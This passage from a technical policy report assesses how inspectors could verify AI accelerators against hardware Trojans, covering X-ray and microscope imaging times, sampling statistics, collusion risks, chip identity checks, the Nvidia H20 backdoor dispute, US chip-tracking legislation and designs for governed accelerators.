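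In 2024 the Swiss team reached a resolution of 4 nanometres on a piece of a commercial chip made in a 7-nanometre process. It had found that a slight wobble in the X-ray beam was blurring the patterns. To correct for this, the researchers took many short exposures at each position, used the differences between them to work out where the beam had been, and added together those taken with the beam in the same place. The image showed individual transistors, but the sample was again a pillar, less than 5 micrometres across, which the team had cut out with an ion beam. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) gives the scanning time as 40 hours.

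Later work has mostly aimed at faster imaging and better software. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, write that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection of chips. They propose to save time by making use of chips' flat, layered structure. *BeST* (2026) tests a new way of computing the image on a 40-nanometre microcontroller, which its researchers thinned from the back and scanned at a synchrotron in Hamburg. The image is made up of cubes 8.8 nanometres wide.

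MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports that an AI agent at Argonne National Laboratory used live X-ray images to decide where to scan next and found the boundary between two regions of a chip. Finding the right spot can take up much of a team's time at a synchrotron, so an agent like this could help inspectors reach a governance block sooner, though it would not speed up the detailed scan.

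The researchers call these methods non-destructive, which is a fair description of the imaging. But an accelerator that has lost its package and nearly all the silicon from its back is unlikely to return to a data centre, and a high dose of X-rays can also damage a chip. Unlike grinding, the method preserves the scanned sample. If one state reported a Trojan and another denied it, the second could scan the same piece again at a synchrotron of its choice.

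### X-ray instruments that fit in a laboratory

Synchrotrons are hard to access, and Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nanoscale X-ray Tomography of Integrated Circuits using a Hybrid Electron/X-ray Microscope* that neither a foundry nor a security agency could house one. Their group at NIST built a smaller instrument from a modified electron microscope. Its electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, and the platinum gives off X-rays from a spot less than about 100 nanometres wide.

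The X-rays spread out from the spot and cast an enlarged shadow of the circuit, so no lens is needed. The circuit sits about 10 micrometres from the source and the detector is 256 millimetres away, which magnifies the shadow about 25,000 times.

In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) fitted this instrument with a much larger detector. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, compared with more than 200 hours before. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, fine enough to show the chip's 160-nanometre wires clearly. Using less than two hours of the data produced nearly the same image.

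The team reconstructed the circuit without using the layout file, then checked the result against the file, which is roughly what a verifier would want from an independent inspection. The instrument might already be useful for inspecting small areas of an older governance chip. But the sample had been heavily prepared, thinned to six circuit layers with a total thickness of 3.3 micrometres on 8.6 micrometres of silicon. An accelerator's wires would also be much too fine for the instrument to resolve. Fonseca and colleagues expect their next version to double the resolution, but that would still be only around 40 nanometres.

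Commercial X-ray scanners typically have a resolution of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. The same paper concludes that chipmakers have no great options for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres in their own laboratories.

### How long a whole accelerator would take

The 40-micrometre circle that Holler and colleagues scanned in 2019 has an area of π × 20², or about 1,257 square micrometres. At 60 hours per circle, an 800-square-millimetre die would take

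(800,000,000 ÷ 1,257) × 60 hours ≈ 38 million hours,

or about 4,400 years. If the circle had been a square 40 micrometres wide, the answer would be 3,400 years.

Other synchrotrons have scanned chips faster. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes a scan at Argonne that covered 25 by 93 micrometres of a 16-nanometre chip in 12.5 hours, about nine times the 2019 rate. The table applies the same calculation to each scan.

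| Scan | Detail | Area and time | Time for 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Light Source, 2019, coarse | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm in 30 hours | 30 years |
| Swiss Light Source, 2019, fine | 19 nm | Circle 40 µm wide in 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| Argonne, 2022 | 14 nm image cubes | 25 × 93 µm in 12.5 hours | 490 years |
| Swiss Light Source, 2024 | 4 nm | Pillar under 5 µm wide in 40 hours | Over 180,000 years |
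| NIST laboratory instrument, 2026 | 75–80 nm | About 360 µm² in 10 hours | 2,500 years |

(The size of a cube in a computed image is not the same as its resolution, which is usually coarser. The Argonne team also used a neural network trained on other circuits to double the sharpness of its pictures. A verifier should be wary of that, because such a network might draw what a normal circuit looks like where a Trojan makes this one unusual.)

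Holler and colleagues foresaw a 10,000-fold increase in the useful X-rays. Improvements to the synchrotron would provide a factor of 100, a beam with a wider range of wavelengths a factor of 10, and mirrors in place of the existing focusing optics another factor of 10. If scanning sped up by the same amount, the 4,400 years would shrink to about five months.

An estimate of five months is probably too optimistic. In the fine scan of 2019, each diffraction pattern took about 0.14 seconds to record. At 10,000 times the speed, the detector would have to record about 72,000 patterns a second, and the stage would have to move the chip fast enough to keep up. The detector at Argonne recorded 500 a second. The researchers were more cautious, and expected the extra X-rays to allow a scan of one square millimetre at 50 nanometres in less than 30 hours. At 30 hours per square millimetre, scanning an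 accelerator die would take 2.7 years and produce a much less detailed image.

Nineteen nanometres is also too coarse for the finest wiring in a 4-nanometre-class chip. Under the scaling rule behind the forecasts, the number of X-rays needed grows roughly with the fourth power of the sharpness, so an image twice as sharp needs 16 times as many. The researchers expected a 10,000-fold increase to take them from 19 nanometres to 2 in the same time, which roughly fits the rule, since (19 ÷ 2)⁴ is about 8,100. Improving the resolution from 19 nanometres to 9.5 would lengthen the five months to about seven years.

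Physics Today reported that an upgrade of the Swiss Light Source, then due for completion in 2025, could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. Even at that speed, scanning a whole die at 4-nanometre resolution would take more than 4,600 years. An undated article in *In the News*, from the Information Sciences Institute in California, describes a research programme that aimed to image a square centimetre in 25 days at a resolution better than 10 nanometres. An accelerator die would take 200 days at that rate, but none of the published scans comes close to that speed.

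Levi and Aeppli call it impractical to scan an entire chip at the highest resolution and recommend zooming in on an area of interest. At the Argonne rate, scanning a 2-square-millimetre governance block would take about 15 months, while an electron microscope takes about three days to image the cells of a 28-nanometre chip. The X-ray scan would include the wiring, which would have to be uncovered layer by layer for an electron microscope, but the difference in time is still very large. For now, X-rays are more useful for examining a few suspicious spots, such as cells that looked wrong or ambiguous in another test.

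### What the accelerator's package gets in the way of

Most of these samples were bare pieces of chip, whereas an AI accelerator is a package of several dies. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* describes the usual arrangement. A compute die and stacks of memory dies sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose wiring connects them. The interposer sits on a package substrate, which solder balls join to the circuit board.

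The compute die normally lies face down, which suits infrared inspection because its back is on top. But a metal lid or cooler covers the die, and the inspector has to remove it and clean off the heat-conducting material. A careful technician can often do this without breaking the accelerator, but the buyer may lose the warranty, and a cracked die would be expensive. Inspecting the die before final assembly would avoid most of the risk, but someone could tamper with the device afterwards.

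Infrared would reveal much less about the memory. A stack may contain up to 16 memory dies, and the wiring in the top one blocks the view of everything under it, including the bottom die, which holds the stack's control circuits and handles all data passing between the memory and the processor. The compute die hides the interposer in the same way. The bottom die and the interposer would both be good places for an implant that copies data.

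The newest manufacturing processes may also block the view of the compute die. Intel's 18A process puts the wires that supply power on the back of the die, between the camera and the transistors. Infrared cannot pass through metal, so a camera would capture little besides the power wiring. Nvidia's B200 does not have this feature, but later accelerators may. Inspectors who use electron microscopes to view the cells from behind, as Puschner's team did, would also have to remove the power wires first.

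X-rays can pass through thin metal, so wiring on the back would obstruct them less, but thickness limits them. The memory stack alone can be 775 micrometres high, about 26 times the 30-micrometre penetration depth that Levi and Aeppli give. If about 37% of the X-rays pass through each 30 micrometres, only about six in a trillion would get through the stack. More energetic X-rays penetrate much further, and the Hamburg experiment used X-rays with about twice the energy of those in the first Swiss one. However, more energetic X-rays also interact less with the fine structures the inspector wants to see.

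For a detailed scan, the inspector would therefore have to separate the compute die from the interposer and polish it down to about 20 micrometres without cracking it. The 2019 sample was 2.5 millimetres wide, and an accelerator die has more than 100 times its area. The Swiss instrument accepts areas of up to 12 by 12 millimetres, so the inspector would also have to cut an 800-square-millimetre die into at least six pieces, and the saw would destroy the circuits along each cut.

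Coarser X-ray scanners, already on sale, may be better suited to inspecting the whole package. Without opening it, an inspector could look for an extra die, an antenna or an unexpected connection among parts that are many micrometres wide, and compare the images with the maker's assembly drawings. Dense metal and the size of the package would make the finest connections difficult to see. The scanners also cannot check gates, so a malicious circuit inside one of the expected dies would not show up.

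## Probability models: from a few inspected chips to a whole shipment

Taking an accelerator apart ruins it, so inspectors can check only a sample of a shipment, and customers install the rest. How much inspectors can learn about the unopened chips from a clean sample depends largely on how many chips the attacker altered, and an attacker who fears discovery will alter as few as possible.

### The chance of catching an altered chip

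Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough testing of a random sample of finished governance devices, perhaps one in a thousand. Suppose inspectors pick each device with probability p, and an attacker has altered n of them. Each altered device escapes the sample with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The inspectors therefore pick at least one altered device with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

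With p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000 altered devices, the probability that the sample contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same formula and result in a footnote, but they mislabel the formula as the probability that the sample contains none, which is (1 − p)^n, or 37%.

Picking an altered chip helps only if the inspectors then find the change. If they find it with probability s, their overall chance of success is

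1 − (1 − ps)^n.

Puschner's team found three of the six replaced gates on its 28-nanometre chip, so 0.5 is a reasonable value of s to try.

| Altered chips | Chance of discovery, s = 1 | Chance of discovery, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

The second formula assumes that each inspection of an altered chip has an independent chance of finding the change. This is reasonable if a speck of dust hid the altered gate on one chip, because the next chip will probably be clean in that spot. But the assumption fails if the attacker swapped two gates that look identical under the microscope, since the change is then invisible on every chip. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' method can reveal a particular change at all. Their chance of detecting an attack that altered 1,000 chips is then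 half of 63%, or about 32%, and it can't exceed 50% however many chips they inspect.

Faster inspection can also lower s. Baker and colleagues suggest taking many copies of a chip and stripping each one down to a different layer, so that inspectors can image all the layers at once. This works well if every chip carries the same Trojan. But if only some chips are altered, each in one of its 100 layers, inspectors who look at one layer per chip have a 1 in 100 chance of looking at the altered layer of an altered chip. With 1,000 such chips in a shipment, a one-in-a-thousand sample would then have a 1% chance of finding the change instead of 63%.

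None of these percentages is the probability that a shipment is clean, which also depends on how likely tampering seemed beforehand. Say a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody altered 1,000 chips and a 90% chance that nobody altered any. After a clean sample, with perfect inspection, the probability of tampering falls to

(0.1 × 0.37) ÷ (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9) ≈ 4%.

If the verifier had feared 10 altered chips instead of 1,000, the probability would fall only from 10% to 9.9%.

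### Small batches and single wafers

A laboratory is more likely to have a fixed number of chips to destroy than a fixed probability. If it takes t chips from a batch of N, of which a are altered, its chance of getting at least one altered chip is

1 − C(N − a, t) ÷ C(N, t),

where C(N, t) is the number of different samples of t chips that it could draw from N. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on chips that check their own results, uses this model to ask how many chips inspectors must destroy for a 99% chance of success. For 50 altered chips in 100,000 it gives 8% of the batch, and for 5 in 10,000 it gives 58%. (The formula gives closer to 9% and 60%.) The altered share is the same in both cases, but the smaller batch contains fewer altered chips to find. If only one chip is altered, the inspectors have to destroy 99% of the batch.

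If t randomly chosen chips all pass an inspection that catches every alteration, a verifier can be 95% confident that the altered share of a large shipment is below about 3/t. For 100 clean chips the limit is about 3%, so a shipment of 100,000 could still contain about 3,000 altered accelerators. At the 28-nanometre speed, one electron microscope would take about ten months to image the cells of the governance block on those 100 chips.

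A foundry can alter part of a batch by making a second version of one mask. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a foundry that alters a few of the chips for a bank's login cards, so that destroying a handful to inspect them would probably reveal nothing. A 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 60 accelerator dies of 800 square millimetres. If the foundry used the altered mask on only one wafer, a sample of one chip in a thousand would have only a 6% chance of including a die from that wafer.

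Inspectors could do much better by taking one die at random from every wafer, which would guarantee a die from the altered wafer. This would use up about 1 in 60 dies, and the inspectors would need a reliable record of which wafer each die came from. An attacker could respond by altering only a few dies per wafer, but switching masks partway through a wafer is unusual, and people in the factory might notice.

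### How many chips an attacker needs

Sampling works much better against an attacker who wants to evade limits on AI development than against one who wants to steal a single model and may need only one altered chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates how many Nvidia H100 accelerators it would take to finish training runs of various sizes in a year. The table shows how a one-in-a-thousand sample would perform against two of these training runs and against the theft of a model.

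| Attacker's aim | Altered chips | Chance of discovery, s = 1 | Chance of discovery, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 1.27 × 10^26 operations | 4,030 | 98% | 87% |
| Train a model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations | 314 | 27% | 15% |
| Extract one model | 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Shavit assumes that the chips run at full speed all year. Real training is less efficient, so a run would need more chips and inspectors would be more likely to discover it. But if accelerators were three times as fast, the larger run would need only about 1,340 of them, and the chance of discovery would drop from 98% to 74%.

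Sampling also has to deter attackers who might accept some risk of being caught. Flashbots proposes comparing the reward for a successful attack with the penalty for discovery. If the chance of discovery is d, an attack is not worthwhile if the penalty exceeds the reward multiplied by (1 − d)/d. When d is 63%, a penalty of about 0.6 times the reward is enough. When d is 0.1%, the penalty has to be 999 times the reward, which is hard to arrange when the reward is one of the world's most powerful AI models.

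Shavit's own proposal relies on a much cheaper kind of inspection. Chips would occasionally record traces of what they were training, and inspectors would read the records on a random sample of chips and look for physical tampering. Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to check 232,000 chips a year to catch training runs of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Imaging just the governance block on that many chips would take about 2,000 electron microscopes and destroy every chip. But Shavit's method works only if the chips' records are accurate, and a Trojan added at the factory could falsify them.

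*TPAD* builds a check into every chip to catch rare Trojans. In one example, a circuit performs a Fourier transform, a common calculation in signal processing. An extra circuit computes one number from the input and another from the output, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than rounding error. For a transform of 128 values, the check increased area by 7.4% and caught 99% of the simulated changes to the logic. It can catch only Trojans that produce wrong results, so it would miss one that leaked a model through the chip's power consumption while leaving every result correct.

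### Overseeing the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose sampling as the last of several safeguards, after cameras, sealed packaging, independent testing and random routing. An inspector from each major bloc would be present in every production facility at all times, and staff would be checked for links to intelligence agencies. Engineers could lock some of the machines to the approved design, so that making anything else would require permission from the international body in charge.

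*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories as highly feasible and achievable in less than a year. That seems plausible for cameras, inspectors and interviews with employees. The report also proposes that inspectors confirm that a few randomly selected chips match the approved design. This is harder, for the reasons found in the microscope experiments.

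Random routing makes it difficult for an attacker to steer altered chips to a laboratory it controls. If each chip goes to one of four laboratories at random and the attacker controls one of them, the chance that ten altered chips all go there is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. This helps only if the honest laboratories can detect the alteration, and a Trojan with a rare trigger would probably pass their electrical tests.

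Random delivery to customers is more useful, because it forces an attacker to alter more chips. A customer that buys a tenth of the accelerators produced would receive, on average, a tenth of the altered ones. To get 1,000 altered accelerators to that customer, its accomplices would have to alter about 10,000, and a one-in-a-thousand sample would then almost certainly include at least one of them. Random delivery protects less if many customers answer to the same government and can pool what they receive. It also does little to prevent the theft of a model, because altering ten chips would give the customer one on average, with only a 1% chance of discovery.

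Inspectors would give the sampled devices unusual inputs meant to provoke errors, test whether the devices disable themselves when tampered with, and image them in detail. Aarne and Petrie would allow inspectors to save money by imaging only some of the sample. If inspectors imaged one in ten, p would fall to 1/10,000 for any Trojan that only imaging can reveal, and their chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices would fall from 63% to 10%.

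Aarne and Petrie also want the whole procedure published, with rewards for anyone who finds a weakness and intelligence agencies authorised to try to break it. Keeping it secret would help little, since the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know it anyway.

### Choosing the sample at random

A buyer could order extra accelerators, pick some at random and have them destroyed. If the foundry can't predict the choice, this gives the buyer evidence about the rest. It gives a foreign state much less, because the buyer and the manufacturer might be working together and might pick chips they know to be clean. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots' forum, sketches a procedure for convincing outsiders:

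1. The manufacturer lists every chip in a public registry.
2. A public source of random numbers determines which chips the laboratories will destroy.
3. The laboratories publish their findings.
4. Buyers register, and another random draw divides the remaining chips among them.

The manufacturer has to register its chips before the draw, because otherwise it could keep the altered ones out of the sample. Two rival states could produce the random numbers themselves. Each would choose a number in secret and publish its hash. Once both hashes were public, the states would reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither could change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number would not match the published hash. The second state to reveal could still refuse if it disliked the result, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a violation.

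A laboratory might also save money by reporting chips as clean without looking at them. The workshop notes suggest including some deliberately altered chips, with their identities sealed until the results are in. This would also measure s. If a laboratory found all 20 planted chips, for example, the verifier could be 95% confident that the laboratory would find at least 86% of similar changes. But the manufacturer would have to make sabotaged chips on purpose, which, according to the notes, could create new openings for an attack. Puschner's team avoided this problem by altering the layout files instead of the chips, and a verifier could do the same with the files it gives to each laboratory.

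False accusations are harder to handle. Flashbots proposes that a second inspector check any chip reported as altered, but this works only if the first inspection left enough to examine. Otherwise the manufacturer can claim that the images came from another chip. The workshop notes suggest doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount, or stopping halfway and keeping the remains as evidence. Electronic authentication may no longer work on a half-destroyed chip, so someone would need to have marked it or filmed it from the moment it left its sealed package.

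### Linking the inspected chips to the installed ones

A clean sample is useless if somebody replaces the remaining chips before installation. Serial numbers offer weak protection. US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI servers to China, and that non-working replicas were substituted for them during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while the company's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

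Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming a chip's identity cryptographically while it is switched on. Each chip holds a secret key, and the registry lists the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector checks the signature against the registry. A replica without the key cannot produce a valid signature. The inspector should first disconnect the server from any network so that a replica cannot pass the number to the real chip elsewhere and return that chip's signature.

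The signature proves only that the device can use the right key. If a factory worker copied the key when loading it, an altered chip could use the copy. Flashbots prefers that the chip create its own key with a random number generator and store it in memory that nothing else can write to. Flashbots would combine this with a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. A sabotaged random number generator could still produce guessable keys, so inspectors would have to examine that part of the sampled chips especially closely.

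Flashbots also notes that creating the key as late as possible, for instance when the operator receives the chip, gives fewer people a chance to steal it. But the registry needs an identity for every chip before the random draw. One solution might be to give each chip a temporary key at the factory and have the chip create a permanent one on delivery, with the first key signing the second. Anyone who had stolen the temporary key could try to register a false permanent key, so inspectors would have to witness the change.

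Protective enclosures create another gap. Infrared inspection needs the bare back of the chip, so it has to happen before an enclosure covers it. A second inspector can then check the enclosure but not the chip inside. Flashbots suggests choosing at random which chips go to their second inspector without the enclosure, and destroying some of the enclosed ones.

Taking some of the sample after installation may be the simplest way to cover delivery. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name random chips by their identifiers and check them for tampering at data centres and storage sites. To check for smuggling, Avellar and Grunewald suggest ordering owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. They would return the chips afterwards and expect little disruption, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia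 accelerators found that operators already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

Inspectors could also use such recalls to obtain chips for destructive imaging. Anyone who had altered or swapped chips at any earlier stage would risk discovery, whereas a sample taken at the factory can reveal only what happened before the chips left. The owner would have little time to prepare a substitute, and the chip's key would make substitution harder. The manufacturer or the international body would have to pay for the destroyed accelerators. Imaging recalled chips would not help against an attacker who steals the keys that authorise the devices, because that attack requires no altered chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists this threat.

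### When several checks fail together

Aarne and Petrie describe their safeguards as largely independent and consider it extremely difficult to get past all of them. If three independent checks each miss 20% of attacks, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that one government secretly controls all three. The chance that an attack succeeds is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 11%.

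Almost all of this comes from collusion. Adding a fourth check that the same government could control would not bring the figure below 10%.

Baker and colleagues consider a government that coordinates a chip's designer, manufacturer and users against the verifier. The framework that Rekhi and colleagues developed for NIST shows why such a group is more dangerous than its members acting separately. An analyst first decides what the attackers want, how they could get it and which stages of production would give them an opportunity, then scores each possible conspiracy on the framework's ten-point scale. The scores only rank the conspiracies, so they can't serve as probabilities in a formula like the one above.

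One of the framework's two case studies is the theft of a design protected by logic locking. The manufacturer contributes the layout and long experience with other companies' designs, and the user contributes a working chip, so together they can carry out a SAT attack. A company that assembled the design from separate blocks can also help by showing them how to divide the circuit into smaller pieces.

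Sampling can fail in a similar way if the foundry colludes with the clerk who runs the draw. The foundry can alter chips but doesn't know which ones the inspectors will choose. If the clerk tells it in advance, or rigs the draw, all the altered chips can go to customers, and the chance of discovery falls from 63% to zero. A designer could also tell the foundry which cells look alike under a microscope.

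Rekhi and colleagues reason in their other case study, on hardware Trojans, that a larger conspiracy would insert more Trojans, making it more likely that at least one stays hidden. That holds for an attacker who doesn't mind if inspectors find the others, but a verifier would probably reject the whole shipment after finding one. If inspectors have an independent 20% chance of finding each of five Trojans, they have a 67% chance of finding at least one. Conspirators would probably do better to pool their knowledge and hide a single Trojan very well.

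The best protection against collusion is to divide the checks between parties that are unlikely to cooperate, such as rival states. Each state could run its own laboratory and draw its own sample. But a state that doesn't trust the other's results can count only its own. If the two split a one-in-a-thousand sample equally, each has a 39% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips. For each to have the original 63% chance, they would together have to destroy one chip in every 500.

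## Proposals for governed AI accelerators and what each leaves to inspect

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. More than a year later, no inspection of the chip's interior had settled whether it contained functions that Nvidia had not disclosed. Several proposals for governed accelerators would raise the same suspicion, but they differ greatly in how much silicon a state would have to check.

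### The H20 dispute

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the statement in which the Chinese regulator gave two reasons for concern. US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Neither reason is evidence about the H20 itself. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but a formal security review can follow. The US memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its chips.

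Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, quotes an Nvidia spokesperson denying that the chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia also argued that its chips should never have them. It cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the backdoor undermined users' confidence.

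Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), an article from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, describes how someone could build a backdoor into an H20. A circuit in the power management module could cut the power after, say, 500 hours of use. Start-up firmware could be set not to run if the chip was in the wrong place. An update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, could deliver a command that activates a hidden function.

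The article gives no measurements or images of an actual H20. Of the methods it describes, only the power circuit would have to leave a trace in the hardware, so even a perfect microscope inspection would miss a backdoor in the firmware or in a later update. A buyer could rule out a 500-hour timer by running a chip for three weeks, but not a timer set for two years. The article also cites an American think tank's report, which found that leading AI chips already have many of the functions needed for on-chip governance. That is plausible, since many chips check the signature on their firmware, but such a check is not a remote off-switch.

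According to Reuters' *Article says US firm's chip is 'neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced'* (2025), the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. It is hard to see what proof Nvidia could have offered. Chinese laboratories could buy H20s and take them apart, but without the confidential layout file they would have nothing to compare the chips against, and imaging one die with an electron microscope might take years. The regulator claimed to have information behind its accusation, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*. No physical evidence of a backdoor seems to have become public, and Nvidia does not seem to have published anything that would let outsiders rule one out.

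The commercial consequences came before any evidence. Less than two weeks after the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging firms from using the H20, especially for government work. Later that month, 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had told China very clearly that the H20 had no backdoor.

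Chinese demand for Nvidia's hardware continued after the affair. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices and other documents and found planned and completed projects worth over $3 billion that were tied to restricted Nvidia processors. Those buyers evidently considered the risk of a backdoor acceptable, or had no better choice.

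### What US law requires of accelerators

In early December 2026, US law still did not appear to require any governance function in an accelerator. The newest export rule regulates data centres, and since 19 November it has required overseas ones to have a US licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

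The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, could change this. The Chinese regulator was alluding to proposals of this kind in its summons. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the original bill would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location within 180 days. The government would then study further mechanisms, such as tamper protection or limits on a chip's performance, and could make them compulsory within two years. Bill Huizenga, one of the sponsors, denied that the bill would mandate spyware or kill switches, according to Dataconomy's *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip back doors for China* (2025).

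The drafters later gave the government more choice. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip. Only the signals would require the accelerator itself to do anything. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

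A location check would work by timing how long the chip takes to sign a random number and return it to a trusted server. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

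Critics cited by CSIS say smugglers could fool the check with relays or artificial delays. This seems too strong, because a delay can make a chip look farther away but never closer. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler would have to copy its secret key to a device in Singapore. The critics' stronger objection is that many data centres have no outside internet connection and owners leave some chips switched off, so a chip's failure to respond does not prove it was smuggled.

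In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill who trained as a physicist, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking. He admits they never put this in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

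In a 2025 blog post, Nvidia distinguished hardware kill switches from optional software that the user controls. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will now require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its accelerators to use its monitoring software, which provides some tracking but is still not a kill switch.

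If the US government trusts Nvidia, a location check leaves little silicon to inspect. The government mainly needs to know that nobody can extract or copy the key. But a foreign buyer would want to know that the chip reports its location and does nothing else, which would require checking the whole accelerator and all its firmware.

### How much silicon each design leaves to check

More ambitious proposals are meant to support agreements between states that do not trust each other's chipmakers. The table assumes an 800-square-millimetre accelerator.

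| Design | What must match the published design | Inspection that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guarantee processor | One small chip, its firmware, its links to the accelerator and the enclosure | Electron microscope on a sample, infrared if the process is old enough |
| Paired guarantee processors | The circuit that compares their outputs, and the enclosure | Electron microscope or infrared |
| Embedded off-switches | About 4 mm² of security blocks, plus the wiring that makes the accelerator depend on them | Audit of the confidential layout file, then electron microscope on a sample |
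| Guarded data centre with re-execution | No part of the accelerator, but optical parts and cabling | Direct examination, with laboratory tests of sampled parts |

### A separate guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would put the rules for an accelerator in a guarantee processor beside it. This processor would produce claims that another state could verify about what the AI chip has done or will be able to do. Aarne and Petrie also discuss rulesets that can change only if several parties approve, with a baseline ruleset as a fallback. The guarantee processor's firmware and the approvers' keys therefore matter as much as the processor's gates, and inspection under a microscope can't show what someone later loads into memory.

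The processor could be small, which would make it easier to inspect. Basilisk, the open 130-nanometre chip from Benini's group, covers 34 square millimetres. At the speed Puschner's team achieved on its 90-nanometre chip, one electron microscope would image all the cells of a chip that size in about 23 days. Inspectors could also use infrared pictures to distinguish many of the cells without destroying the chip, and the designer could publish the layout.

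But Basilisk's link to other chips is too slow for it to monitor an accelerator's computations, so a similar processor would have to rely on summaries supplied by the accelerator. Suppose the rules cap a training run at 10^25 operations and the accelerator counts them. If a Trojan in the accelerator left nine of every ten operations out of the count, the owner could perform 10^26 while an untampered guarantee processor signed a report of 10^25. A separate power meter would show that the accelerator was busy, but not what it was computing.

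The designer could give the guarantee processor control of the accelerator's power supply, so that stopping the accelerator would not depend on the accelerator itself. The processor would still need accurate information to determine when to cut the power, and a buyer might reasonably call the arrangement a kill switch.

A faster guarantee processor could monitor the data itself, but it would need a more advanced manufacturing process, whose layouts are confidential and whose cells are harder to inspect. Even then, a sabotaged accelerator could hide stolen information in normal-looking traffic. Inspecting the guarantee processor alone therefore confirms that its rules are the published ones, but not that the accelerator sends it accurate inputs.

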